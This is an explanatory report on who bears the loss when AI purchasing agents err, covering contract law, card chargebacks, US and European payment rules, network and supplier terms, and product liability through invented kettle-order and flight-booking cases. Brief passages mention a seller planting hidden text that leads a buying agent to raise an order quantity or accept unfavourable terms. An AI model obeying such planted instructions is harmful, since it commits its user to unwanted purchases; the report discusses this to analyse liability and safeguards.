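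But the platform may not be neutral. Quoine traded on its own exchange, so it had an interest in having the trades undone. A marketplace that charges commission earns more from a sale that stands. The conflict is greater if the marketplace also provides the agents, as Meta does with Muse on Facebook Marketplace, because it would then be judging mistakes by its own software. The draft terms allow for a platform whose system acts for both buyer and seller. They attribute to each user only the kind of action that user would otherwise have taken, so the order belongs to the buyer and the acceptance to the seller. But they don't settle who should review a disputed trade. Users who care about this can look for a platform that sends disputes to an outside reviewer.

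Consumers have extra protection. Under EU law, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it goes against good faith and creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. A marketplace rule that every agent purchase is final, whatever went wrong, would be open to challenge. Attribution option B might be too, if it let a shop veto a consumer's honest complaint. The drafters accept that their terms would need changes before being used with consumers. Businesses get less protection, although German courts also review standard terms between companies.

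### Purchases between strangers

Most of what makes exchange rules work is missing when two agents meet for the first time on the open web. The retailer and the wholesaler in the original kettle case share no common body or rulebook, and neither has a regulator concerned with kettle sales.

The lack of a market price matters less for standard goods such as kettles, because an agent could find a dozen comparable offers in a second. A rule that cancels sales more than, say, 30% away from the typical price would protect a wholesaler whose agent had misplaced a decimal point. It would not protect a retailer whose agent had ordered the wrong quantity, because there is no market quantity to compare the order with. The rule would also fail for one-off goods. In Anthropic's office market, a lab-grown ruby sold for almost twice as much in one run as in another, and nobody could say which price, if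 either, was the error.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Cancelling a share trade the same evening only means changing some records, but kettles have to be shipped back, and a hotel room that stood empty last night can't be resold. A short deadline can still work if the seller waits before performing. Two strangers' agents could agree that either side may withdraw within four hours and that nothing leaves the warehouse before then. For most business purchases, a four-hour delay would do almost no harm, and it would give a person time to notice a €190,000 bill. Goods that are scarce or change price quickly are harder, since the buyer could use the four hours to look for something cheaper. The seller might charge a small fee for withdrawing, which is roughly how the German rule on compensation discourages the same behaviour.

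Someone still has to put such terms in the contract. A selling agent could send a standard set of terms with its offer, and the buying agent could accept them along with the price. The buying agent would then be choosing the rule that governs its own mistakes. An agent that confuses cartons with kettles may also accept a clause that makes every order final, and one that follows hidden instructions could be made to accept it. It is safer for the user to decide in advance which terms the agent may accept, and to have it refuse any others.

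Order limits avoid this problem because they need nobody else's consent. The retailer could have capped its agent at €20,000 an order without telling the wholesaler, and the cap would have applied to purchases from any seller in any country. But software outside the agent has to enforce the cap, blocking any larger order whatever the agent decides. Knight's $2 million limit was set on an account but did not block orders.

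## What payment rules reverse and what they leave

Contract law determines whether a buyer owes the price, but a buyer who has already paid may be able to get the money back under payment rules, sometimes within weeks and without suing anyone. For a consumer who paid by card, these rules can be more useful than a good legal argument against the seller.

In another invented case, a traveller tells an agent to book a return flight for the third weekend in June for no more than €1,000. The agent buys a non-refundable €900 ticket for the second weekend instead. The airline listed the dates correctly and will fly as promised. The traveller wants the €900 back.

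### How a card dispute works

A card payment has four parties, plus the network that connects them, such as Visa. The traveller is the cardholder, and the bank that issued the card is the issuer. The airline is the merchant, and the bank or processor that collects its card payments is the acquirer. A dispute passes along this chain:

1. The traveller tells the issuer what is wrong with the charge.
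2. The issuer files the complaint under one of the network's reason codes and usually credits the traveller in the meantime.
3. The issuer takes the amount back from the acquirer through the network. This reversal is the chargeback.
4. The acquirer collects the money from the airline, normally with a fee on top. If the airline has gone bankrupt, the acquirer bears the loss.
5. The airline accepts the loss or sends evidence that the charge was proper.

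In a fraud dispute, the cardholder denies authorising the payment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the issuer can then pass the loss down the payment chain unless the merchant proves that the payment was properly authorised and authenticated. In a consumer dispute, the cardholder admits making the payment but says the goods never came or weren't as described.

When an agent books a traveller's flight for the wrong weekend, the purchase doesn't fit the rules for unauthorised payments or misdescribed purchases. The traveller gave the agent the card and told it to buy a flight, and the airline sold the ticket that its website described. Card networks offer little help to a buyer who authorised a purchase, received it and doesn't want it. Monica Eaton, who founded the dispute company Chargebacks911, told TechRound that the networks built their systems on the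 idea that "the cardholder either did or did not authorise this transaction". When an agent makes the purchase, the answer depends on what the user told it and what it inferred.

The traveller may still win. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) points out that the reason code depends on the cardholder's complaint, so the same ticket can come back as fraud or as a consumer dispute. (Chargeflow sells dispute services to shops, so it benefits if the risk sounds large.) The airline then has to answer with evidence, and an agent's order leaves less of it. The internet address belongs to the agent's supplier, and there is no record of a person comparing flights. The usual identity check for online card payments, 3-D Secure, may send a code to the cardholder's phone, which the law firm FBT Gibbons notes an agent can't receive. The issuer may lack information too, as PYMNTS's *Panel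 Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

An airline that did nothing wrong can lose €900 because it has no record of the instruction "third weekend". A signed mandate would provide that record if the airline received it.

Disputes also cost merchants more than the lost sale. In the US and the EU, among other places, Visa's monitoring programme can apply to a merchant when fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of its online sales and total at least 1,500 a month. Chargeflow gives a hypothetical example in which customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agent orders. A shop that gets a fifth of its orders from agents would then have an overall dispute rate of 1.68%. A shop near the threshold would have a good reason to turn agents away.

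### Debit and credit cards in the United States

The US federal rule Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. A consumer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two business days loses at most $50, and one who reports it later can lose up to $500. A consumer who still hasn't reported it 60 days after the bank statement has no protection against transfers made after that.

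These protections apply only if the transfer was unauthorised, meaning that someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of Regulation E, a consumer who gives a card or code to someone else, such as a relative or co-worker, is fully liable if that person spends more than the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it.

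Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents and calls the question between users and their banks largely settled. But Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* finds no clear answer in US law on who is responsible for an agent's incorrect payment. One source of doubt is whether software can be the "person" to whom a consumer hands a card. The Bureau had issued no guidance on agents by November 2026, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026).

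Whether the agent counts as a person may matter less than it seems, because the traveller bears the loss either way. If the agent is a person, the traveller handed it the card, and if it is only a tool, the traveller used it to make the payment. The traveller's best argument is that the company running the agent is certainly a person, and its actual authority arguably covered only the third weekend. If the company used a single-purpose payment token, the traveller could add that they never handed over the card, but a bank would reply that setting up the token amounts to the same thing.

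FBT Gibbons gives a smaller example, in which an agent told to buy a replacement filter buys the wrong one at double the price. The consumer probably has no claim under Regulation E, although the people who wrote the rule never decided this. In March 2026, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the Bureau to change the rule so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. Meanwhile, banks are writing the stricter reading of the rule into their terms. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) describes one such notice from November.

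Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, caps the loss from unauthorised use at $50. But apparent authority is enough to make a payment authorised, so an agent that exceeds its instructions is more likely to bind the cardholder than under Regulation E. Regulation Z still lets consumers dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The cardholder has 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge, and the issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days.

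On a straightforward reading, the traveller's claim fails here too, because the airline agreed to deliver a flight on the second weekend. But Goodwin expects that consumers who simply dislike an agent's choice will describe it as a failure of delivery or acceptance. If the issuer credits the cardholder, the merchant bears the loss in practice.

### Unauthorised payments in Europe and the UK

The EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive and the UK regulations that copied it in 2017 treat a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment. A payer who acted without fraud or gross negligence bears at most €50 in the EU, or £35 in the UK.

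These rules protect cardholders well when a thief uses the card. They help much less when an agent makes a mistake, because consent to a payment usually covers only the payee and the amount, not the travel dates. The agent paid a real airline €900, within the €1,000 limit, so a bank could fairly say that the traveller had agreed to the payment and that the dates are a matter between the traveller and the airline.

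One article of the directive comes closer, giving payers eight weeks to claim a refund if they approved a payment through the seller without knowing the exact amount and it turned out higher than they could reasonably have expected, as when a car rental firm adds charges after the car comes back. The article might help someone who asked for a cheap flight and whose agent paid €2,000 for it, but it doesn't help someone whose agent paid a normal fare for the wrong dates.

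HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, acknowledges that the current regulations predate AI and may not fully allow for agents. Question 15 asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but the Treasury doesn't propose an answer. It has separately committed to repealing the detailed rules on strong customer authentication so that the financial regulator can write more flexible ones. The current rules normally require two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* adds that the UK government's AI adoption plan for finance lists uncertainty over liability as a material barrier.

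The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, and the Treasury had published no response by 16 November. The EU has provisionally agreed to replace its directive, and the Treasury asked whether the UK should follow any of the changes.

### What Visa and Mastercard have added

Visa published its first rules for agent purchases on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The 24 October edition, as Chargeflow describes it, has a section on agentic payment providers, Visa's term for companies that run paying agents. A provider must verify the cardholder's identity and obtain consent before it stores a card or acts on an instruction, and each instruction must have an expiry date. The provider may buy only within criteria that the cardholder set, and must keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days.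 Visa can disqualify a provider.

The section also makes the cardholder responsible for any action the provider takes, as if the cardholder had made the payment. This fits poorly with the duty to stay within the cardholder's criteria. An agent that books the wrong weekend has broken that duty, but the traveller is still responsible for the booking. Visa has added no dispute procedure for agents and hasn't explained how an issuer should weigh the responsibility rule.

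The rule may be weaker than it looks, because Visa writes its rules for the financial institutions in its system. The traveller never signed them, and they can't take away the traveller's rights under Regulation Z or European payment law. To bind the traveller, a bank would need to put the same rule in its own card agreement, and even then it could apply only where the law allows. The rule is still useful for the airline to cite when it contests a fraud claim.

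Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons compared the two networks in spring 2026. Mastercard instead handles agent payments through programmes such as Agent Pay, in which registered agents pay with their own tokens. It asks for clear user intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but its published principles don't cover who bears a loss. If an agent buys the wrong ticket with a Mastercard, the bank has to rely on rules written for human shoppers. Worldpay, a payment processor, considers it largely unresolved how the merchant, issuer and agent platform should split the loss when a dispute goes beyond plain fraud.

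### The American Express promise

American Express has gone further. On 14 April 2026 it announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error. It issues the cards that the promise covers as well as running the network, so it can absorb such a loss without asking another bank. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions, and words the whole promise as something for the future:

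- The card is a US credit card that American Express issued itself.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express a record of what the cardholder wanted, which the cardholder authenticated.
- The purchase deviates from that record.
- The cardholder has first tried to return the purchase, where a return is possible.

American Express's protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. The company may refuse a claim if it can't verify the request, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples of words that are too subjective. It can also change the terms at any time, and it had not finished its specifications for registering agents when it published the terms.

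A ticket for the wrong weekend is close to an ideal claim, since anyone can compare the dates. It is uncertain whether "reasonable charges" would include the extra cost of a late ticket for the right weekend. In an example from Goodwin, a claim would probably fail because the agent follows every instruction. The ticket it books is still useless, because the passenger has to clear customs and check the bags in again during a one-hour connection.

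The announcement covers cardholders and leaves open whether American Express will pay for these claims itself or recover the money from merchants. If it recovers the money, a seller that delivered exactly what the agent ordered would pay for the agent's mistake.

### Transfers and stablecoins

A bank transfer has no equivalent of the chargeback. Once the money has reached the other account, the payer's bank can ask for it back, but the recipient can normally refuse. Banks can sometimes stop suspected scams. The UK lets them delay certain payments for up to 72 hours when they suspect that someone has tricked the customer, but an agent's honest mistake is not grounds for a delay.

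US law on commercial payment orders and wires is harsher still. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, an unauthorised payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. A company that gives its agent the credentials for that procedure therefore has little basis for recovering an unauthorised payment from its bank.

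A consumer can reclaim a European direct debit payment within eight weeks without giving a reason. Companies that use the separate business version give up this right.

Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets a website request payment and an agent pay immediately in stablecoins, with no person involved. FBT Gibbons explains that these payments settle instantly and give the payer no right to reverse them, and that Regulation E's protection against unauthorised transfers doesn't apply. Stablecoin issuers can often freeze tokens, but they mostly do so when courts or the police order it, which doesn't help a buyer who got the wrong plane ticket. In the UK, the Treasury says that stablecoins are not yet regulated as a means of payment.

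Developers can build in protection beforehand. Fenwick notes that some protocols can enforce spending limits in code. A €1,000 limit, however, would have allowed the €900 ticket. The Treasury describes a program that pays a supplier only on signed receipt of the goods.

### The flight under each payment method

| How the agent paid | What the traveller can try | Who probably bears the €900 |
|---|---|---|
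| US credit card | Dispute the charge as unauthorised or not as agreed | The traveller on the law; the airline if it can't show what the traveller authorised |
| US debit card | Claim an unauthorised transfer | The traveller |
| EU or UK card | Claim a refund for an unauthorised payment, or a chargeback | The traveller, if the payment was within the agent's limits |
| US American Express card with a registered agent, once the promise takes effect | Ask the airline for a refund, then claim | American Express, unless it recovers the money from the airline |
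| European direct debit | Reclaim the money within eight weeks | The airline at first, but it can still demand the fare |
| Bank transfer or stablecoin | Ask the airline | The traveller |

The table assumes that the agent bought the ticket on its own. If the traveller saw the dates and approved the purchase, as users of ChatGPT Wallet must, nearly every claim is weaker. Under its wallet terms, OpenAI neither decides nor funds refunds unless the law requires it to.

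Getting the money back also doesn't cancel the contract. After a chargeback or a returned direct debit, the airline can still claim that the traveller owes €900, and may win if a court treats the agent's booking as the traveller's. Few airlines would sue over that amount, especially in another country, so in practice the payment rules often determine who bears the loss.

### When the issuer and the merchant are in different countries

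A card dispute crosses borders more easily than a lawsuit. A traveller in Hamburg can complain to a bank in Hamburg without going before a foreign judge, and a Singapore airline has to respond through its own bank, the acquirer, because both banks belong to the same card network.

But the law that protects the cardholder binds only the issuer. Under EU law, a German bank must refund an unauthorised payment even if the merchant is in Singapore. Visa's rules determine whether the bank can recover the money from the merchant, and Visa's regional and national rules apply only to banks and merchants in that region or country. If no reason code fits, the German bank bears the loss. By contrast, a US issuer that credits its customer under Regulation Z may pass the loss to a foreign merchant that Regulation Z doesn't bind.

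Some protections exclude certain cross-border payments. For example, the EU refund right for unexpectedly high charges doesn't apply when the seller's payment provider is outside the EU.

### The kettles, paid in advance

So far in this example, the Hamburg retailer has owed the Singapore wholesaler €190,000 but has not paid it. Suppose instead that its agent paid the full price by bank transfer when it placed the order. If the contract stands, the loss is still €81,000. Paying up front makes a difference when the retailer has a right to undo the contract.

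The right to avoid an order is worth much less once the buyer has paid. In variant A under German law, the retailer can avoid the order but must compensate the wholesaler for the €12,000 it spent shipping the kettles to Hamburg and back. If the retailer hasn't paid, it keeps its €190,000 and the wholesaler has to pursue it for the €12,000. If it has paid, it must get €178,000 back from a company in Singapore, which may well believe that the contract stands under Singapore law.

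Prepayment also creates a risk unrelated to the carton mix-up, because the retailer could lose the entire €190,000 if the wholesaler goes bankrupt before shipping.

Paying by company card would help the retailer if the kettles never arrived, but it would help much less with the surplus, because the retailer received the 500 cartons it ordered. Even in variant C, where the wholesaler planted hidden text to raise the quantity, the retailer would have to persuade its bank that an accurate description of the kettles was part of a deception.

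Paying in stages gives better protection. With a 20% deposit, the agent would have sent €38,000, and the wholesaler would have had to ask for the other €152,000 later. Anyone who had to approve that second payment could still have caught the mistake.

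## Claims against the company that built or runs the agent

If the order for 500 cartons stands, the Hamburg retailer can still try to recover the €81,000 it loses on the surplus from the California company whose software ordered 5,000 kettles instead of 500. Its best claim is for breach of contract, but the software company wrote that contract.

### What suppliers promise

Suppliers' terms generally make the user responsible for an agent's purchases. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users decide how much access and authority their agents get and are "responsible for transactions made on your behalf". They must set limits, review what the agent does and take any errors to their bank or payment provider. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for all of Claude's actions, which Anthropic warns "may not be error free or operate as you intended". Anthropic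 also tells users not to rely on an action without independently confirming it, which is hard when the agent makes purchases while the user is asleep.

It's not clear what "responsible" means here. It may only mean that the user owes the seller the price, which is usually true anyway, or it may also mean that the user gives up any claim against the supplier. Courts often interpret an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it, and EU law requires them to do so in consumer contracts.

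Other clauses limit how much the supplier pays. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals in most of the world, and its *Europe Terms of Use* apply to those in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. Companies sign a separate business agreement, which OpenAI revised in May 2025.

| Terms | What the supplier promises | The most it will pay |
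|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | The service "as is" | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is higher |
| OpenAI, consumers in Europe | Reasonable skill and care | No fixed limit |
| OpenAI, business agreement | A service that materially matches its documentation | Twelve months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Anthropic, consumers | The service "as is" | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is higher |

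If the traveller whose agent bought a €900 ticket for the wrong weekend pays $20 a month for the agent, they could recover at most $240 under OpenAI's terms for most of the world and $120 under Anthropic's. Anthropic's terms also exclude liability for direct losses as far as the law allows, so the traveller might recover even less.

### Where consumer law overrides the terms

Under a 1993 EU directive, unfair standard terms don't bind consumers, whether they appear in a supplier's terms or in marketplace rules. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the supplier performs badly. A $100 cap on the supplier's liability for an agent's mistake would be an obvious term to challenge.

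A 2019 directive on digital services requires a service to match its description and do what consumers can reasonably expect. The supplier can depart from the second requirement only if the consumer expressly accepts a specific shortfall, so a general warning that agents make mistakes wouldn't be enough. The directive's remedies are repair, a price reduction or an end to the contract. It leaves damages to national law, so it lets the traveller end the subscription but doesn't guarantee recovery of the €900.

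OpenAI's European terms are much more generous to users than its other terms. Read literally, they make OpenAI responsible for reasonably foreseeable losses it causes, even if it was diligent. A ticket for the wrong dates is a foreseeable result of letting software buy tickets. OpenAI could reply that the traveller caused the loss by giving vague instructions or failing to review the booking.

This protection does not apply when the same person uses the same account for business. An addendum to the European terms restores the cap of twelve months' fees or $100 and applies California law. A café owner who asks ChatGPT to order coffee for the café therefore has much less protection than one who orders it for home.

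### The retailer's contract claim

The retailer is a business, so these consumer rules don't protect it. If the agent's supplier uses terms like those in OpenAI's business agreement, the retailer must first show a breach. Those terms don't guarantee accurate output and make the customer responsible for checking it, so the retailer would need to find something the supplier promised in the documentation that the agent didn't do. "Converts pack sizes automatically" would be enough, but "places orders for you" probably wouldn't, because the agent did place an order.

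The agreement excludes indirect and consequential damages, including lost profits. The retailer would call the €81,000 a direct loss, because it spent the money on goods it hadn't asked for. The supplier would answer that the loss came from a separate contract with a wholesaler and from a weak resale market. Courts differ on how to distinguish direct from indirect loss, and either side could win.

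The cap also limits the retailer's recovery to €7,200 if it pays €600 a month, which is about 9% of its €81,000 loss. To recover the full loss, it would need to be paying €6,750 a month.

The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so the retailer might recover more than that by showing that the supplier had known for months that its agent confused cartons with single items and hadn't fixed it. But if the supplier had labelled the agent a beta version, the retailer would recover nothing under terms like OpenAI's, which exclude all liability for beta services.

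German law would be more favorable to the customer, because courts there review liability caps in standard terms, even between companies. A supplier can't use such terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, or to limit its liability for breach of an essential duty to less than the typical foreseeable loss. If a cap fails this test, the court ignores it entirely rather than raising it. But OpenAI's agreement is governed by Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area, so the German rules might never apply.

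Even without a cap, the retailer may not recover €81,000. In variant A, German law would have let it avoid the order and pay the wholesaler €12,000 for shipping. If the retailer had that option and missed the deadline, the supplier could argue that it owes no more than €12,000. The supplier would also argue that the retailer was partly at fault because the total order had no limit. If the court blamed the retailer for half of that €12,000 loss, the supplier would owe €6,000, which is less than the cap.

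The claim is stronger if the supplier secretly took a commission from the wholesaler. This would probably count as wilful misconduct, so the cap wouldn't protect the supplier. It is less certain that the supplier also owed the retailer loyalty, as a human buying agent would. Under OpenAI's business agreement, for example, OpenAI and the customer are not each other's agents, but a court would normally look at what the supplier did as well as how the contract describes the relationship.

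### Product liability

In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't need a contract or proof of carelessness. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software that runs on the supplier's servers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent released earlier can be covered if the supplier substantially modifies it after that date, for example through an update.

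Several of the directive's rules seem to favour people harmed by an agent. Suppliers can't exclude liability under the directive in their terms. Claimants can sue the maker of a defective component, who could be the developer of the underlying model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also sue its importer or authorised representative. Courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

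But the directive gives compensation only to natural persons, so the retailer, a company, can't claim. It also covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes

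The traveller is a natural person but still has no claim, because paying €900 for the wrong flight isn't one of these kinds of damage. If the agent had deleted the traveller's family photos while making the booking, the directive could cover the cost of restoring them. If it had ordered a medicine the traveller was allergic to, the directive could cover the hospital bill and lost wages. A bad purchase alone is pure economic loss, which a recital to the directive expressly lists as not triggering liability.

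The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants under US product liability law to argue that an agent was defective because it lacked guardrails or didn't ask for human approval before high-stakes actions. Courts would then ask whether a safer design was feasible. For the kettles it clearly was, since a warning above €20,000 would have cost almost nothing. But California has refused since *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965) to make manufacturers strictly liable for purely financial losses. The claimant in that case, a haulier whose truck didn't work properly, recovered his losses under the manufacturer's express warranty instead.

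### Negligence

A negligence claim would rest on the supplier's carelessness, such as releasing a purchasing agent without testing it on goods sold in cartons. The liability cap may also limit what the retailer can recover for negligence, since suppliers can word their caps to cover it, as Anthropic does. The larger obstacle is that courts are reluctant to award damages for pure economic loss.

In an English case from 1972, *Spartan Steel v Martin*, contractors digging up a road cut the power to a steelworks. The company recovered for the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but got nothing for four more melts it couldn't carry out while the power was off. Judges worry that one careless act could make someone liable to an unlimited number of people. They also think that businesses can divide financial risks by contract.

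Countries differ on whether someone can sue in negligence for purely financial loss. Section 823 of the German Civil Code protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not wealth in general. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), California's supreme court refused to let a borrower sue a bank for negligently handling his application to change a loan, because the claim arose from their contract. Singapore's courts are more open to such claims. Since 2007, they have used one test for all kinds of loss, which asks how close the parties were and whether there are policy reasons against liability. But a contract that divides the risk weighs against a claim there too.

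Fraud is the main exception, and would help a retailer whose supplier had concealed a commission. Another exception is a careless statement that someone reasonably relies on, which is how Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada over its chatbot. Suppose the kettle contract allowed either side to withdraw within four hours, and the agent wrongly reported that it had bought 500 kettles for €19,000. Relying on the report, the retailer let the period run out. A court could treat the report as the supplier's own false statement to its customer. But in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the 1963 English case that opened the way to such claims, the claim itself failed because the bank had given its statement "without responsibility". Suppliers' terms commonly contain similar wording.

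In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal made little difference to the retailer, because a purchasing agent probably wouldn't have counted as high-risk and the proposal left each country to decide which losses a claimant could recover.

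### The defence that the AI did it

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, it prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. A supplier therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the model ordered 500 cartons on its own and that nobody at the company decided to.

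AB 316 doesn't create a claim. The retailer must still prove a breach and a loss that the law compensates, so the supplier can still rely on the cap and the rule about purely financial losses. The supplier can also dispute that the harm was foreseeable or point to somebody else's fault. The foreseeability argument may bring back part of the old defence. A supplier that had tested its agent on 10,000 orders without seeing one carton mix-up could say that it had no reason to expect this one, without claiming that the agent acted on its own.

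The word "used" also covers the retailer. If the wholesaler sued the retailer for harm caused by the retailer's agent, and California law applied, the retailer couldn't blame the software either.

### Several suppliers and one mistake

Several companies may contribute to a single purchase. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that Alibaba's Accio Work assembles a "squad" of specialised agents for each goal, and can request quotations and negotiate with suppliers over several rounds. Some systems pass tasks to agents built by other companies. If the retailer's agent passed the kettle order to another company's sourcing agent, and that agent bought on a marketplace, each company could blame the next.

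Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company isn't responsible for third-party features that business customers choose to use. The *User Authorization Agreement (to Alibaba.com)* frees Alibaba.com from responsibility for claims connected with Accio. A retailer that contracts with three companies could find that each has excluded responsibility for the others' mistakes.

Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that existing law doesn't fit chains of agents from different companies. In product liability, for example, the company that assembles a product may be liable for its parts, but that assumes the company chose them. An agent may pick another company's agent while it works. She also thinks AB 316 doesn't make clear which of several companies loses the defence that the AI acted on its own. This seems wrong, because the wording covers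 anyone who developed, modified or used the system. The gap in the statute is that it doesn't divide the loss among them.

In tort, the court has to work out what each company contributed to the loss. The retailer may avoid this problem by suing its own supplier in contract, because a company that promises a service normally answers for the subcontractors it uses to provide it. The supplier would then have to pursue the others.

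Suppose the retailer asked for "500 kettles", its agent passed on "500 units", and the sourcing agent took a unit to be a carton. A court might assign 50% of the fault to the supplier, 30% to the sourcing company and 20% to the retailer for not setting an order limit. Their shares of the €81,000 would then be €40,500, €24,300 and €16,200 respectively.

If the two companies are jointly liable, the retailer can collect the full €64,800 from either one. If each owes only its own share and the sourcing company is bankrupt, the retailer loses another €24,300. These figures assume the court allows a claim for purely financial loss. The claim against the sourcing company is the weaker of the two because the retailer has no contract with it.

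The whole division depends on the words "500 units". If the first agent had passed on "500 single kettles, not cartons", the sourcing company would bear nearly all the suppliers' share. Running the agents again is not a reliable way to find out what was passed on, because a language model may respond differently the second time. Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a log at each handoff, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. One of her options for dividing the loss is to presume that the company behind the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. That seems sensible for purchases, since this company decides whether its agent may delegate and is usually the only one the user has dealt with.

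Until such rules exist, the retailer depends on records that other companies hold. Under its business agreement, OpenAI deletes a customer's inputs and outputs within 30 days after the contract ends, unless the law requires it to keep them or the parties have agreed otherwise in writing. A retailer should therefore export its logs before cancelling the service.

### Claims by the wholesaler

If the retailer goes bankrupt, the wholesaler may have shipped 5,000 kettles and received nothing, which gives it a reason to sue the company that supplied the retailer's AI agent. It would probably lose unless the supplier lied or had acted as the retailer's legal agent without authority. The wholesaler has no contract with the supplier, and its loss is purely financial. OpenAI's business agreement also rules out claims by third parties under it.

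People without a contract have had some success against AI suppliers elsewhere. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software had screened them for employers. The court reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. The ruling doesn't help the wholesaler much, because it rests on discrimination laws that cover an employer's agents.

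If the wholesaler won, the retailer could still end up paying. OpenAI's business agreement requires the customer to cover third-party claims related to its inputs and outputs, and the liability cap doesn't apply to this duty. In Germany, the retailer could avoid the order and owe €12,000 for shipping. If the wholesaler then recovered its lost profit of €25,000 from the supplier, the supplier could try to recover that amount from the retailer. If it succeeded, the retailer would pay €37,000 in total.

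### Lawsuits so far

No court appears to have decided whether a supplier must pay for a bad purchase by its agent. The best-known lawsuit over AI shopping, Amazon's case against Perplexity, is about access to Amazon's site, not a shopper's losses. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) describes a complaint about Perplexity's failure to disclose when its Comet agent was shopping for a real person. In March 2026, the trial judge barred Comet from Amazon's accounts, reasoning that it had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit later set aside that order and held that the user is the one accessing Amazon. Suppliers could therefore argue that the purchase is the user's own act too.

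Some agents' purchases may be going wrong despite the lack of judgments. A shopper who can recover at most $240 has little reason to sue, and OpenAI sends most disputes with users outside Europe to private arbitration, so a claim might never reach a public court.

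## Which party can prevent the loss most cheaply

So far, who bears the kettle loss has depended on which country's law applies, how the retailer paid and what its supplier wrote in the terms of service. Economists who study liability start instead with who could have prevented the mistake. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 that accident law should do justice and keep the total cost of accidents low. As Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain, that total includes the cost of preventing accidents, insuring against them and settling claims, so preventing an accident is a waste if it costs more than the accident would.

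The cheapest cost avoider is the party that could have prevented the loss for the least money. In the simplest version of the theory, that party should bear the loss, because it will then weigh the cost of prevention against the harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives the total to minimise as x + p(x)h, where x is the cost of a precaution, p(x) is the probability of a loss with that precaution in place, and h is the size of the loss.

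### A quantity check on the kettle order

If one order in 1,000 goes wrong the way the kettle order did, and each mistake costs €81,000, the expected loss is €81 per order. A quantity check compares the number of single items in an order with the number the user asked for. If it cuts the error rate to one in 5,000, the expected loss falls to €16.20. The check then saves €64.80 per order, so it is worth using if it costs less than that.

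The retailer, its supplier or the wholesaler could run such a check. These costs are invented:

- The retailer has an employee spend five minutes on each order, at €48 an hour.
- The supplier spends €200,000 on building the check into its agent and spreads the cost over two million orders.
- The wholesaler asks the buyer to confirm the number of single kettles whenever an order looks large. It does this for one order in 20, at a cost of €10 each time.

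| Who checks | Cost of the check per order | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €81.00 | €81.00 |
| Retailer | €4.00 | €16.20 | €20.20 |
| Supplier | €0.10 | €16.20 | €16.30 |
| Wholesaler | €0.50 | €16.20 | €16.70 |

The supplier can prevent the loss most cheaply only because it has so many customers. If it had only 2,000 orders, the check would cost €100 per order, more than it saves, and the wholesaler would be cheapest. A retailer whose orders are all about the same size could prevent the loss more cheaply than either by setting a €20,000 cap, which takes a minute. For a small purchase where a shopper's mistake costs €100, the check saves eight cents per order, so it isn't worth doing even at the supplier's cost of ten cents.

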